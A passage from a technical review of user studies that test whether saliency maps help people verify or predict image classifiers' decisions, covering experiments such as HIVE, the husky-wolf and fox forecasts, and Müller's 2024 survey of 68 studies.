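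Most of the drop in accuracy on dogs came from the adversarial images. On ordinary photographs, people were right 56.7% of the time with the examples and 58.3% with the confidence score alone. These figures and the overall averages imply that on adversarial images, people were right roughly 58% of the time with the examples and 68% with the score alone.

The result also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results for ordinary photographs to match how often each kind of case occurs in the full datasets, where most labels are right. On ImageNet, people were then 84.8% accurate with the confidence score alone and 88.8% accurate with Grad-CAM, the best of the maps. On dogs, people shown the examples became the most accurate group, at 82.9%. They did better than a simple rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50%, which is right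 81.1% of the time. People with the confidence score alone or with a map did worse than the rule.

The examples rose from near the bottom to the top because the network labels 71% of the dog photographs in the reweighted set correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 97.5% of these labels with the examples and 86.7% with the confidence score alone. Most of Grad-CAM's gain on ImageNet also came from correct, high-confidence labels, where it raised acceptance from 92.2% to 98.0%.

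An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the classifier will look helpful if the classifier is usually right on the test examples and harmful if it is often wrong. So people may do better with maps from a more accurate network even if the maps don't help them decide when to disagree.

Eleven machine learning researchers, all doctoral students or postdocs, also took the ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used the examples were right 76.7% of the time. Lay participants had reached 72.6% with Grad-CAM, so familiarity with attribution methods gave the researchers who used it no obvious advantage. Eleven people are too few for a precise comparison, and none of them worked with the confidence score alone.

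### Judging explanations without class names

Someone who recognises a bee eater can reject the label "lorikeet" without using the map. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, prevented this by hiding the class names, so that participants had to judge a prediction from its explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, using ImageNet photographs and the 200 bird species from the gaze study. They tested four methods:

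- Grad-CAM, applied to a ResNet-50.
- BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. Its heatmap shows the evidence that it adds up.
- ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of the image with typical patches from its training photographs.
- ProtoTree, which makes similar comparisons in a sequence of yes-or-no decisions.

In the agreement task, participants saw one explanation at a time and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. In the distinction task, they saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

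| Method and images | Agreement: right predictions believed | Agreement: wrong predictions believed | Distinction: correct when the network was right | Distinction: correct when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
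| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one has been told. But the study had no group without explanations, because people who see neither a class name nor an explanation have nothing to judge, so it can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused. In the dog experiment, people who saw no map accepted 58% of the wrong labels on ordinary photographs.

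The paper reports an average of 40% correct on the distinction task, but the results depended heavily on whether the network was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, people found the correct class 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but did no better than guessing when it was wrong. They may have picked the map that looked strongest. The researchers kept the differences in intensity between the four maps, and the strongest map probably often belonged to the class the network had chosen, so picking it would work only when the network was right.

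Kim and colleagues repeated the agreement task with three example photographs of the predicted class next to each heatmap. With Grad-CAM on birds, belief in correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while belief in incorrect predictions fell only from 67.2% to 63.2%. On ImageNet, belief in correct predictions rose from 70.8% to 78.4%, and belief in incorrect predictions hardly changed. As in the reweighted dog results, the examples mainly helped people accept correct predictions.

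### How much accuracy people would give up for an explanation

At the end of each study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for a self-driving car.

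Taken literally, this means that people would accept six to eleven more errors per hundred images in return for explanations. But participants disagreed widely. In the written answers in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, one participant wanted a large gain in accuracy before giving up explanations, because people have no way to question an unexplained model when it is wrong. Another would have switched for a 1% improvement. The standard deviations, between 7.7 and 9.7 points, are about as large as the averages, so there is no typical rate at which people trade accuracy for explanations.

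The margins may also reflect a wish for a certain level of accuracy, whether or not the model comes with explanations. For the self-driving car, people in the main agreement studies asked for 5.1 points more than ProtoTree's 81.7% accuracy and 17.5 points more than BagNet's 66.7% on ImageNet, which gives totals of 86.8% and 84.2%. The totals for all six methods and datasets in the table above fall between 84% and 89%. Many participants may have considered an accuracy in this range acceptable for a car. Researchers could check this by asking a second group how much more accurate a new model would have to be if neither model came with explanations.

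Participants answered these questions after learning their scores on the main task. Their average rating of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw the scores, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". They still wanted explanations, perhaps because they valued being able to question a decision.

### Maps that hit the object

Researchers often score maps by whether they highlight the object, which requires no participants once someone has drawn a box around it. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with human accuracy:

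- The pointing game counts a map as a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box.
- Intersection over union divides the area shared by the box and the highlighted region by the total area they cover.
- The localisation score draws a new box around the highlighted region and counts a hit if its intersection over union with the human box exceeds 0.5. Two boxes of 100 pixels that share 50 have a value of 50/150, or 0.33, and so count as a miss.

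For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were .21 for the pointing game, .22 for intersection over union and .15 for localisation. The highest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in human accuracy between photographs. For Extremal Perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, all correlations were between −.12 and .07.

The design would have made a stronger relationship hard to detect. Only about two people judged each combination of photograph and map, so the human accuracy for a photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Measurements this coarse pull a correlation towards zero. The analysis also covered only photographs that the network had classified correctly, and most participants gave the right answer on those anyway.

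Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between these kinds of score and people's confidence in a prediction. This may be because a map that hits the object gives people little help in deciding which label is right. They report in their supplementary material that, for ImageNet photographs the ResNet-50 classified correctly, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the object 95% of the time when the map explained the correct class and 93% of the time when it explained the runner-up.

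All these scores measure plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues say the deletion score, which measures fidelity, may also not reflect how useful a map is. They did not test it, so their result doesn't show that fidelity scores also fail to predict how well people check labels.

### Guessing ages with a faulty map

If people use a map to decide how far to trust a network, a map that highlights the wrong things should make them trust it less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 crowd workers who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups also saw the guess of a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, and some saw one of three kinds of map with it:

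- A real map, computed from that network with Integrated Gradients. It mostly highlighted the areas around the eyes and lines on the face.
- A map from a flawed second network. The researchers had trained it on photographs in which the brightness of the background revealed the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- A random map, with bright spots near the edge of the photograph.

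The accompanying guess always came from the same good network, so only the quality of the map varied.

| What participants saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only the photograph | 10.0 years |
| The network's guess | 8.4 years |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 years |
| The guess and a map from the flawed network | 8.5 years |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 years |
| The guess, presented as coming from "Pat the AI" | 8.0 years |
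| The guess as a range of ages | 8.0 years |

Showing people the network's guess improved their accuracy, but none of the maps improved it significantly further. Giving the network a name and a cartoon face, which reveals nothing about how it works, led to the same average error as showing a real map.

The three maps ranked as expected, with the real one first and the random one last, but the differences were not significant. Chu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. The random maps did not significantly reduce trust, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about a year and a half.

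Participants also found the faulty maps surprisingly reasonable. On a seven-point scale, they rated the real maps 5.37, those from the flawed network 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place but accepted the network's age estimates because they seemed about right, even though the maps were meant to help them check those estimates.

### Whether people needed the help

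A defender of saliency maps could argue that people in some of these tests did not need help. Most people recognise a teapot at once, so a bright patch on the teapot adds nothing. The lack of an effect on ImageNet would then reflect the task and be weak evidence about the maps. On this view, maps should help with things people do not already know.

The dog breeds provide such a test, and there Grad-CAM did not help and Extremal Perturbation made people less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. For unfamiliar ImageNet classes, people were right 69.9% of the time with the confidence score alone, 72.2% with Grad-CAM and 73.0% with Extremal Perturbation. This fits the defence, but each figure rests on only about 200 answers, too few to rule out chance. For unfamiliar breeds, people did best with the confidence score alone, at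 61.6%, compared with 60.3% with Grad-CAM and 57.4% with Extremal Perturbation.

A map is therefore not useful just because the task is unfamiliar. The dog results do not fully refute the defence, however, because highlighting a dog's face does not show a layperson which facial feature distinguishes two breeds. People who lack that knowledge may need a comparison between the breeds as well as a highlighted region.

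In the age experiment, people may have benefited from advice about where to look. Chu and colleagues went through 200 maps, noted which parts of the face the network relied on most, and gave one group this summary without the network's guesses. That group's error fell by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the guesses. Showing individual maps without guesses had only small, non-significant effects. A general rule such as "look at the lines around the eyes" may be easier to apply than a new pattern of dots on every face.

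*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes classifiers that search for training photographs with parts matching those in the image being classified. The explanation shows up to five of these photographs and marks the matching parts with boxes, so that a user can compare, for example, the wings in two pictures. About 60 people per condition accepted or rejected labels, half of which were wrong.

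On birds, people were right 69.7% of the time with the better of the two versions, 65.7% with the same photographs without boxes, and 65.5% when they checked a ResNet-50's labels with no explanation. On ImageNet, adding the boxes made no significant difference. Marking parts of the image therefore helped only where the classes were unfamiliar, as the defence predicts. However, the boxes also show what to compare each part with, which a saliency map does not.

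On birds, people with the boxes were also better at telling right labels from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject labels. They accepted 47% of the wrong labels and 86% of the right ones, compared with 59% and 90% for people with no explanation. People shown plain examples, which were chosen by overall similarity and had no matched parts, accepted 67% of the wrong labels, more than people with no explanation.

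Plain examples, which had ranked first in the 2021 experiment, also lost their advantage on ImageNet in this second study. People shown plain examples were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for people shown no explanation. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen point out that each group judged the labels of a different classifier on different photographs, which could explain part of the gap. The 2021 comparison is cleaner because everyone judged the same network.

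Examples taken only from the predicted class may encourage people to agree with the classifier because they show no evidence for another answer. *PCNN* (2023) addresses this by showing one bird from each of several likely species, and reports that this improves people's accuracy. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tries to make the maps themselves more informative. It let 24 people with different levels of birding knowledge add the names of body parts to a heatmap, hide some of the information, or edit the photograph and see how the explanation changed.

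## Maps used to predict what a classifier will do

Engineers and auditors often need to know how a classifier will treat images it has not yet processed, including those it will get wrong. Researchers test whether saliency maps help with this by asking people to predict the classifier's output. A prediction is correct if it matches the output, even when the output is wrong, so people cannot rely only on recognising the object, as they can when checking a label.

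### Learning from examples

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 crowd workers. After excluding inattentive participants, they had about 240 left for each of three classifiers. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted which of two classes it would assign to each of seven new images.

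Most groups saw a saliency map next to each of the five examples, but nobody saw maps of the new images. Colin and colleagues left those out because a map can reveal the classifier's prediction. If a method drew a different pattern for each class, people could use the pattern to predict the classifier's output perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

Each of six groups of about 30 people saw maps from a different attribution method: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input or Occlusion. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Occlusion slides a blank patch over the image and records how far the class score drops. Another group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of visually conspicuous regions, computed without the classifier, to check whether any map would help by making people more attentive.

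The measure of success is called Utility:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{a_K}{b_K}.$$

Here $a_K$ is the share of correct forecasts by people who studied $K$ examples with maps, and $b_K$ is the share by people who studied $K$ examples without maps. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

For a classifier of huskies and wolves, people with Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions. People without maps were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. The three ratios are

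$$\frac{77.6}{55.7}=1.39,\qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2}=1.29,\qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9}=1.34.$$

The overall Utility score summarises the curve through these values. Their average, 1.34, matches the published score.

Because Utility is a ratio, its upper limit depends on how well people do without maps. The limit is about 1.63 for the huskies and wolves, but only 1.33 for the leaf classifier described below, where people without maps were already right three times in four. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods on one classifier than for comparing classifiers.

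### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The husky and wolf classifier was an InceptionV1 network that the researchers had deliberately biased to rely on the background, following Ribeiro and colleagues' snow example. Half of its predictions in the experiment were wrong, so someone who named the actual animal would have predicted its output correctly 50% of the time.

The leaf classifier distinguished birch-family leaves from spindle-family leaves. The researchers chose these families because leaf shape does not separate them, so lay participants had to work out what other features the classifier was using, such as the veins or the edge.

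The last classifier was a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Participants predicted whether it would label a photograph "kit fox" or "red fox", two classes it often confuses. Half of its labels were wrong here too.

The table gives the Utility scores and a measure of how similar the two classes' highlighted regions look.

| Method | Huskies: Utility | Huskies: similarity | Leaves: Utility | Leaves: similarity | Foxes: Utility | Foxes: similarity |
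|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | .241 | 1.10 | .312 | 0.90 | .380 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | .282 | 1.10 | .277 | 0.92 | .410 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | .285 | 1.13 | .286 | 0.93 | .384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | .292 | 1.11 | .411 | 0.98 | .388 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | .304 | 1.13 | .334 | 1.00 | .378 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | .309 | 1.05 | .440 | 0.95 | .378 |
| Control map | 0.95 | – | 1.02 | – | 0.94 | – |

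Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of what the classifier would do with the huskies and wolves. With Grad-CAM, people were right 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% without maps. For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, by about ten percentage points at most. No method helped with the foxes.

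The plain gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on the size of the features. The plain gradient breaks a large area such as a snowy background into scattered specks, but it can trace a thin leaf vein. Grad-CAM's grid covers the background well but is too coarse to trace the vein.

For the huskies and the foxes, people given control maps did worse than people given no maps. Colin and colleagues, and later Müller, take this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the drop was only about 5%, and with 30 people per group it could be due to chance. For the leaves, the control group did slightly better than the group without maps.

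The fox result also comes from only one network and one pair of classes, chosen because the network confuses them, although it is usually described as a result on "ImageNet". Maps might have helped people predict the same network's mistakes on a pair of objects that look less alike.

### More faithful maps did not produce better forecasts

Colin and colleagues used the deletion score to test whether the maps failed on the foxes because they did not reflect what the network used. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. For the huskies and the leaves, some of the least useful methods had the best fidelity scores, and the overall relationship between fidelity and Utility was weak and possibly negative. The insertion score and a third fidelity measure predicted Utility no better.

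Simplicity was a somewhat better guide, at least for the huskies, where the simplest maps were the most useful. The researchers estimated each map's complexity from its compressed file size. The leaves gave no clear result, and the fox maps were about as simple as the rest.

Attribution methods also differ in the shape and complexity of their maps, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, instead controlled how correct the explanations were. They simulated a classifier of time series (measurements plotted as a line over time), so they knew exactly which stretch of the line determined each answer. The highlighted stretch overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

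The 200 participants practised on 20 examples with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 more with the highlighting visible. They did worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. Less correct highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance.

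So large errors in an explanation can make people's forecasts worse, while smaller ones may go unnoticed. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in earlier image studies often differed little in their fidelity scores, so there may have been no effect to find. It is uncertain how far their own result applies to photographs, because they chose time series so that people couldn't rely on what they know about the objects in a picture.

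### Where the network responds, and to what

According to Colin and colleagues, the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence lies but not what the network responds to there. If the highlighted parts look alike in both classes, as the ears of two foxes may, knowing their location does not help people predict which label the network will choose.

To test this, they cut out patches where each method's maps were brightest and measured how similar the two classes' patches looked, using a computed score that approximates human judgements. For every method, the fox patches were more alike than the husky and wolf patches. For the huskies and wolves, the ranking of the six methods by Utility is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by similarity (ρ = −0.99, calculated from the table).

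For the leaves, the same calculation gives only −0.26. Integrated Gradients is a clear exception. Its leaf patches had a similarity of .411, higher than for any method on the foxes, yet its maps significantly improved people's forecasts. This argues against Colin and colleagues' suggestion that maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity. The overall correlation also relies on comparing the fox task with the other two, which differ from it in ways besides similarity, including the network and the images.

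A stronger test is to supply the missing information and see whether people improve. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) did this with a method for finding recurring visual concepts. The method cuts images of a predicted class into crops, records how the network responds to each crop, and finds a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce those responses. Each component is a concept. For each concept, the user sees the crops that express it most strongly, an estimate of its importance, and a heatmap of where it occurs.

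In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary map showed only which parts of the picture mattered. CRAFT linked the label to two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Photographs of shovels tend to include ski pants because people often wear them to clear snow.

On Colin and colleagues' benchmark, CRAFT significantly improved the results in two of the three scenarios, which supports the idea that people need to know what the network responds to as well as where. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that saliency maps are good enough to reveal a simple bias but ineffective in complex cases. Fel pursues two remedies, explaining concepts and training networks to reason more like people.

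### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

A user may also want to know how reliable a classifier is for a whole class of objects. In Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, participants estimated this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using maps made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The analyses covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map.

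For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network classifies correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs of the class the network would get right.

The researchers also computed seven scores from the maps without human participants. Two of these are insertion and deletion. Monotonicity measures whether the class probability rises in step with the map's values as pixels are restored. Sparseness and entropy are meant to measure how concentrated a map is. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. The last score is the share of the map's total value that lies inside a box around the object.

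| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average error in estimated accuracy | lower | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| People: wrong forecasts for single images | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion | higher | .901 | .850 | .874 |
| Deletion | lower | .127 | .069 | .128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | .734 | .830 | .486 |
| Sparseness | lower | .428 | .808 | .556 |
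| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sensitivity | lower | .910 | 1.673 | .901 |
| Share inside the object's box | higher | .39 | .44 | .41 |

People estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or guided backpropagation. For single images, Grad-CAM was significantly better only than LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores. Participants' trust in the maps and satisfaction with them did not differ significantly between the methods, so their opinions would not have identified the most useful method either.

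Average error was only two to three percentage points lower with Grad-CAM than with the alternatives, and every group was still wrong by about 18 points or more. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM is better than no map. Someone who always expects the network to be right might do better than all three groups. If the network classified 70% of the test photographs correctly, for example, that person would be wrong 30% of the time.

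Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from how the maps were displayed. The Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME maps over a faint one, while the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to reduce this difference, but participants in two groups still had to match the map to the photograph themselves.

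The sparseness result is also puzzling, because sparseness and entropy are both supposed to measure conciseness but rank the three methods in opposite orders. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness value as concise, but Quantus, the software library used for both scores, measures sparseness with the Gini coefficient, which rises as a map becomes more concentrated. They may therefore have the direction reversed. If so, guided backpropagation leads on five scores instead of four, and the gap between the computed scores and people's results widens.

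Kares and colleagues then checked within each group whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. With guided backpropagation and LIME, people made smaller errors on classes with better deletion scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they made smaller errors on classes with a larger share inside the box. Several other scores showed the opposite pattern. With LIME, for example, people made larger errors on classes with better insertion scores.

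These associations are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, and there were only 12 classes. If people happened to misjudge one class badly, more than 50 people in a group would make the same error, and the analysis would count each person's error as separate evidence about the score. The researchers conclude that these scores can't replace user studies. The evidence is too weak to show that even deletion or the share inside the box could partly replace them.

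### Noticing features and judging their importance

Two older experiments help explain why forecasts remain difficult. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples, six of which the network had got right. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation.

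Participants' forecasts were correct 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without, a barely significant difference (p = .045). They overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. Across all groups, participants correctly forecast 79.4% of its correct answers but 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses, which is worse than guessing.

The maps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of the features listed by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs, tails and outlines, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. But someone who knows that a horse's legs matter can't tell from that how far the score would fall if a fence hid them. Maps also can't highlight poor contrast or blur, which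 affect the whole image. When the network misses an animal, the map for that animal is often nearly empty.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) examines whether people can tell from maps which of two things matters more to a network. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was often wrong, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out which it had learned to use.

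Fifty crowd workers then looked at maps made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method led workers to the correct answer, the other did not.

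The test on photographs without captions is an imperfect standard because a network that can recognise a cab from either the picture or the word will pass it, even if it relies mainly on the word when both are present. Some answers counted as wrong may therefore have been reasonable. This doesn't explain why the two methods never agreed on the correct answer, and that disagreement is a problem for users whichever answer is right.

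### Comparing the map with one's own explanation

These studies measure whether maps help, but they offer no way to predict whether a map will help with a particular image. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes one. It assumes that people initially expect a classifier to give the answer they would give. They then compare the map they are shown with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and lean towards the label whose imagined map is more similar.

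For an image with two possible labels, $A$ and $B$, the theory reduces to

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{map})}{P(B\mid \text{map})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\;e^{\lambda(s_A-s_B)}.$$

$P(A)$ is the share of people who expect label $A$ without a map. The similarity $s_A$ measures how closely the map matches the regions people mark for $A$, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. $\lambda$ is how strongly similarity affects people's forecasts, which the researchers estimate from the data.

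Suppose a photograph shows a lighthouse with a boat in front of it. Without a map, 70% of people expect the label "lighthouse" and 30% expect "boat". The map mainly highlights the boat, so its similarity is 0.3 for "lighthouse" and 0.8 for "boat". With $\lambda=4$, the odds in favour of "lighthouse" are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{4(0.3-0.8)}=2.33\times 0.135=0.32,$$

which means that only 24% of people now expect "lighthouse" and 76% expect "boat".

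If the classifier labelled the photograph "boat", the map raises the share of correct forecasts from 30% to 76%. But the classifier may have learned that lighthouses often appear with boats, and used the boat as evidence for "lighthouse". In that case, the same map lowers the share of correct forecasts from 70% to 24%, even though it is perfectly faithful. According to the theory, a map misleads people when it looks more like the explanation they would give for the wrong label than the one they would give for the label the classifier chose.

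Yang and colleagues tested how well people predict a classifier's label with and without saliency maps. They used 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group of 41 people chose between two labels without maps, and another group of 46 chose with maps. Two other groups marked the regions they considered important for each label. Without maps, people expected the classifier to choose the correct label 73% of the time, which fits the assumption that they project their own answer onto it.

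Maps raised the accuracy of people's forecasts by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the network was right. The average gain of 8 points therefore depends on the large number of network errors in the test. If both effects stayed the same for a network that was right on 90% of images, maps would slightly reduce overall forecast accuracy. In this experiment, maps lowered forecast accuracy for 33 of the 89 photographs.

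The theory's predictions for individual photographs agreed closely with people's forecasts (ρ = .86). Part of this agreement came from the formula's first factor, because people's answers without a map are already a good guide to their answers with one. The comparison with human drawings also contributed, since removing it made the model fit the data significantly worse.

The formula may also explain the fox result. People would mark much the same parts of the animal for "kit fox" and "red fox", so a map that highlights those parts is about equally similar to both drawings. Then $s_A-s_B$ is close to zero and the map does not change anyone's forecast. Similarly, a map that highlights a snowy background should not help people choose between "husky" and "wolf", because they would mark the animal for either label.

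In Colin and colleagues' experiment, however, such maps helped more than any others. Participants studied several examples and could learn a rule about snow and apply it to new images. The theory describes how people read the map of a single image and does not account for this kind of learning.

Using the theory to choose between maps would still require people to mark the relevant regions of each image for both labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that a program might eventually approximate these markings.

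## When maps help: the evidence of 68 user studies

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, saliency maps helped people predict a network's answers when it was wrong, but slightly misled them when it was right. One experiment with 89 photographs cannot show whether this holds for other networks and tasks. Müller's 2024 systematic review allows a broader comparison because it covers 68 user studies from 52 publications and records what people had to do in each.

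### Finding and sorting the studies

Müller searched four databases in February 2024. Google Scholar alone returned 3,720 results, which were hard to screen by abstract because abstracts often did not mention a user study. The searches yielded 14 of the 52 publications, and following citations to and from publications already found yielded another 22.

The review included studies that measured people's performance with maps computed from a real neural network. Studies that collected only ratings of trust or clarity did not qualify. The review set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics. Most of the maps explained a ResNet, a VGG network or an Inception network, so the results provide little evidence about vision transformers.

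The review describes each study using 70 variables. One is the task focus, which was AI in 54.4% of the studies, the image in 39.7% and both in 5.9%. Another is the "cognitive requirement", meaning what people have to notice or understand to succeed, which can differ even when they answer the same question. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, everyone predicted a classifier's output, but they had to notice a bias in the husky task and understand a confusion in the fox task.

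### Benefits, null effects and costs

Forty-seven studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 (55.3%) found some benefit, 33 (70.2%) some null effect and 14 (29.8%) some negative effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study can fall into more than one category. One study of retinal diagnosis falls into all three because maps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present, less accurate when it was absent, and no more accurate overall.

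The percentages also don't measure effect size. A study counts as showing a benefit whether maps raised accuracy by one point in one of six conditions or by 20 points in all six. Studies with many conditions have more chances to record each kind of result, which may be one reason null effects are so common. Müller warns against reading too much into the figures and relies on comparisons between tasks instead.

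How often maps helped depended on the task. The review's table of studies lists a benefit for 21 of 32 AI-focused studies but only 5 of 15 image-focused ones. (The table marks results for 49 studies with one focus or both, two more than the summary, so the shares are approximate.) Of the five image-focused studies with a benefit, two involved teaching people new categories, one concerned chess and one was the study of retinal diagnosis. The fifth was Lu and colleagues' experiment with food and animals, which compared maps with randomly ordered pixels.

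### Right and wrong predictions

In AI-focused tasks, maps mostly helped when the classifier was wrong. Müller cites four studies with this result, including Yang and colleagues' experiment and interviews with professional developers. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the classifier was right.

The same map can help someone predict a classifier's output and mislead someone making a diagnosis. Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless reflection in a photograph of a healthy retina for a sign of disease, and the map highlights the reflection. Without the map, an engineer predicting the output would have expected "healthy". The map suggests that the classifier has picked up on the reflection, so the engineer correctly predicts "disease". A doctor diagnosing the patient might have ignored the reflection, but now takes it more seriously and may make the same mistake as the classifier.

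Now suppose the classifier correctly detects a small bleed in another retina. The engineer expected the right answer and gains nothing from the map, but the doctor had overlooked the bleed and uses the map to find it.

Prediction correctness therefore changes the value of a map in opposite directions depending on the task. The average effect of maps also depends on how often the classifier is right. If $p$ is the share of right predictions, and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ are the changes in people's accuracy for right and wrong predictions, the overall change is

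$$\Delta=p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}.$$

In Yang and colleagues' AI-focused experiment, the changes were about −3 percentage points for right predictions and +14 for wrong ones. With those changes, maps do more harm than good once the classifier is right on more than 82% of images. If the changes in an image-focused task were +4 points for right predictions and −10 for wrong ones, maps would help only if the classifier were right on more than 71% of images. A more accurate classifier can therefore make maps less useful to the engineer and more useful to the doctor, even if the maps themselves are no better. This assumes that the two effects stay the same as the classifier improves, which is not guaranteed.

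Only the study of retinal diagnosis directly supports the image-focused half of the pattern. Müller also cites the studies that taught people categories, but the review's table does not list prediction correctness as a factor in their results. Müller cites the leaf experiments by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues too, but the same table classifies them as AI-focused. Older research on visual inspection gives the claim more support. In that research, highlighting a suspicious area helps people when the system is right, but when it is wrong, they miss targets outside the highlighted area or report targets that do not exist.

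The AI-focused half has exceptions too. Maps did not help people foresee confusions between the two kinds of fox. In two experiments from *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), people guessed which wrong label a classifier had chosen, and maps made them less accurate. Accuracy fell when the two classes looked alike or when the error came from the background. The second case is surprising because a highlighted background revealed the bias in the husky experiment. People in that experiment had studied several examples of one recurring error, which may be easier than explaining a single mistake.

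### When knowing the location is enough

According to Müller, maps help when people can solve the task by finding where the relevant information is. The next table applies this idea to the review's main results.

| Task | What the location tells people | Effect of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a classifier's bias | That it uses the background or another irrelevant area | Mostly helpful |
| Learn how a classifier tells two kinds of leaf apart | Which part of the leaf to compare | Helpful |
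| Learn a new category | Which feature to look for next time | Helpful |
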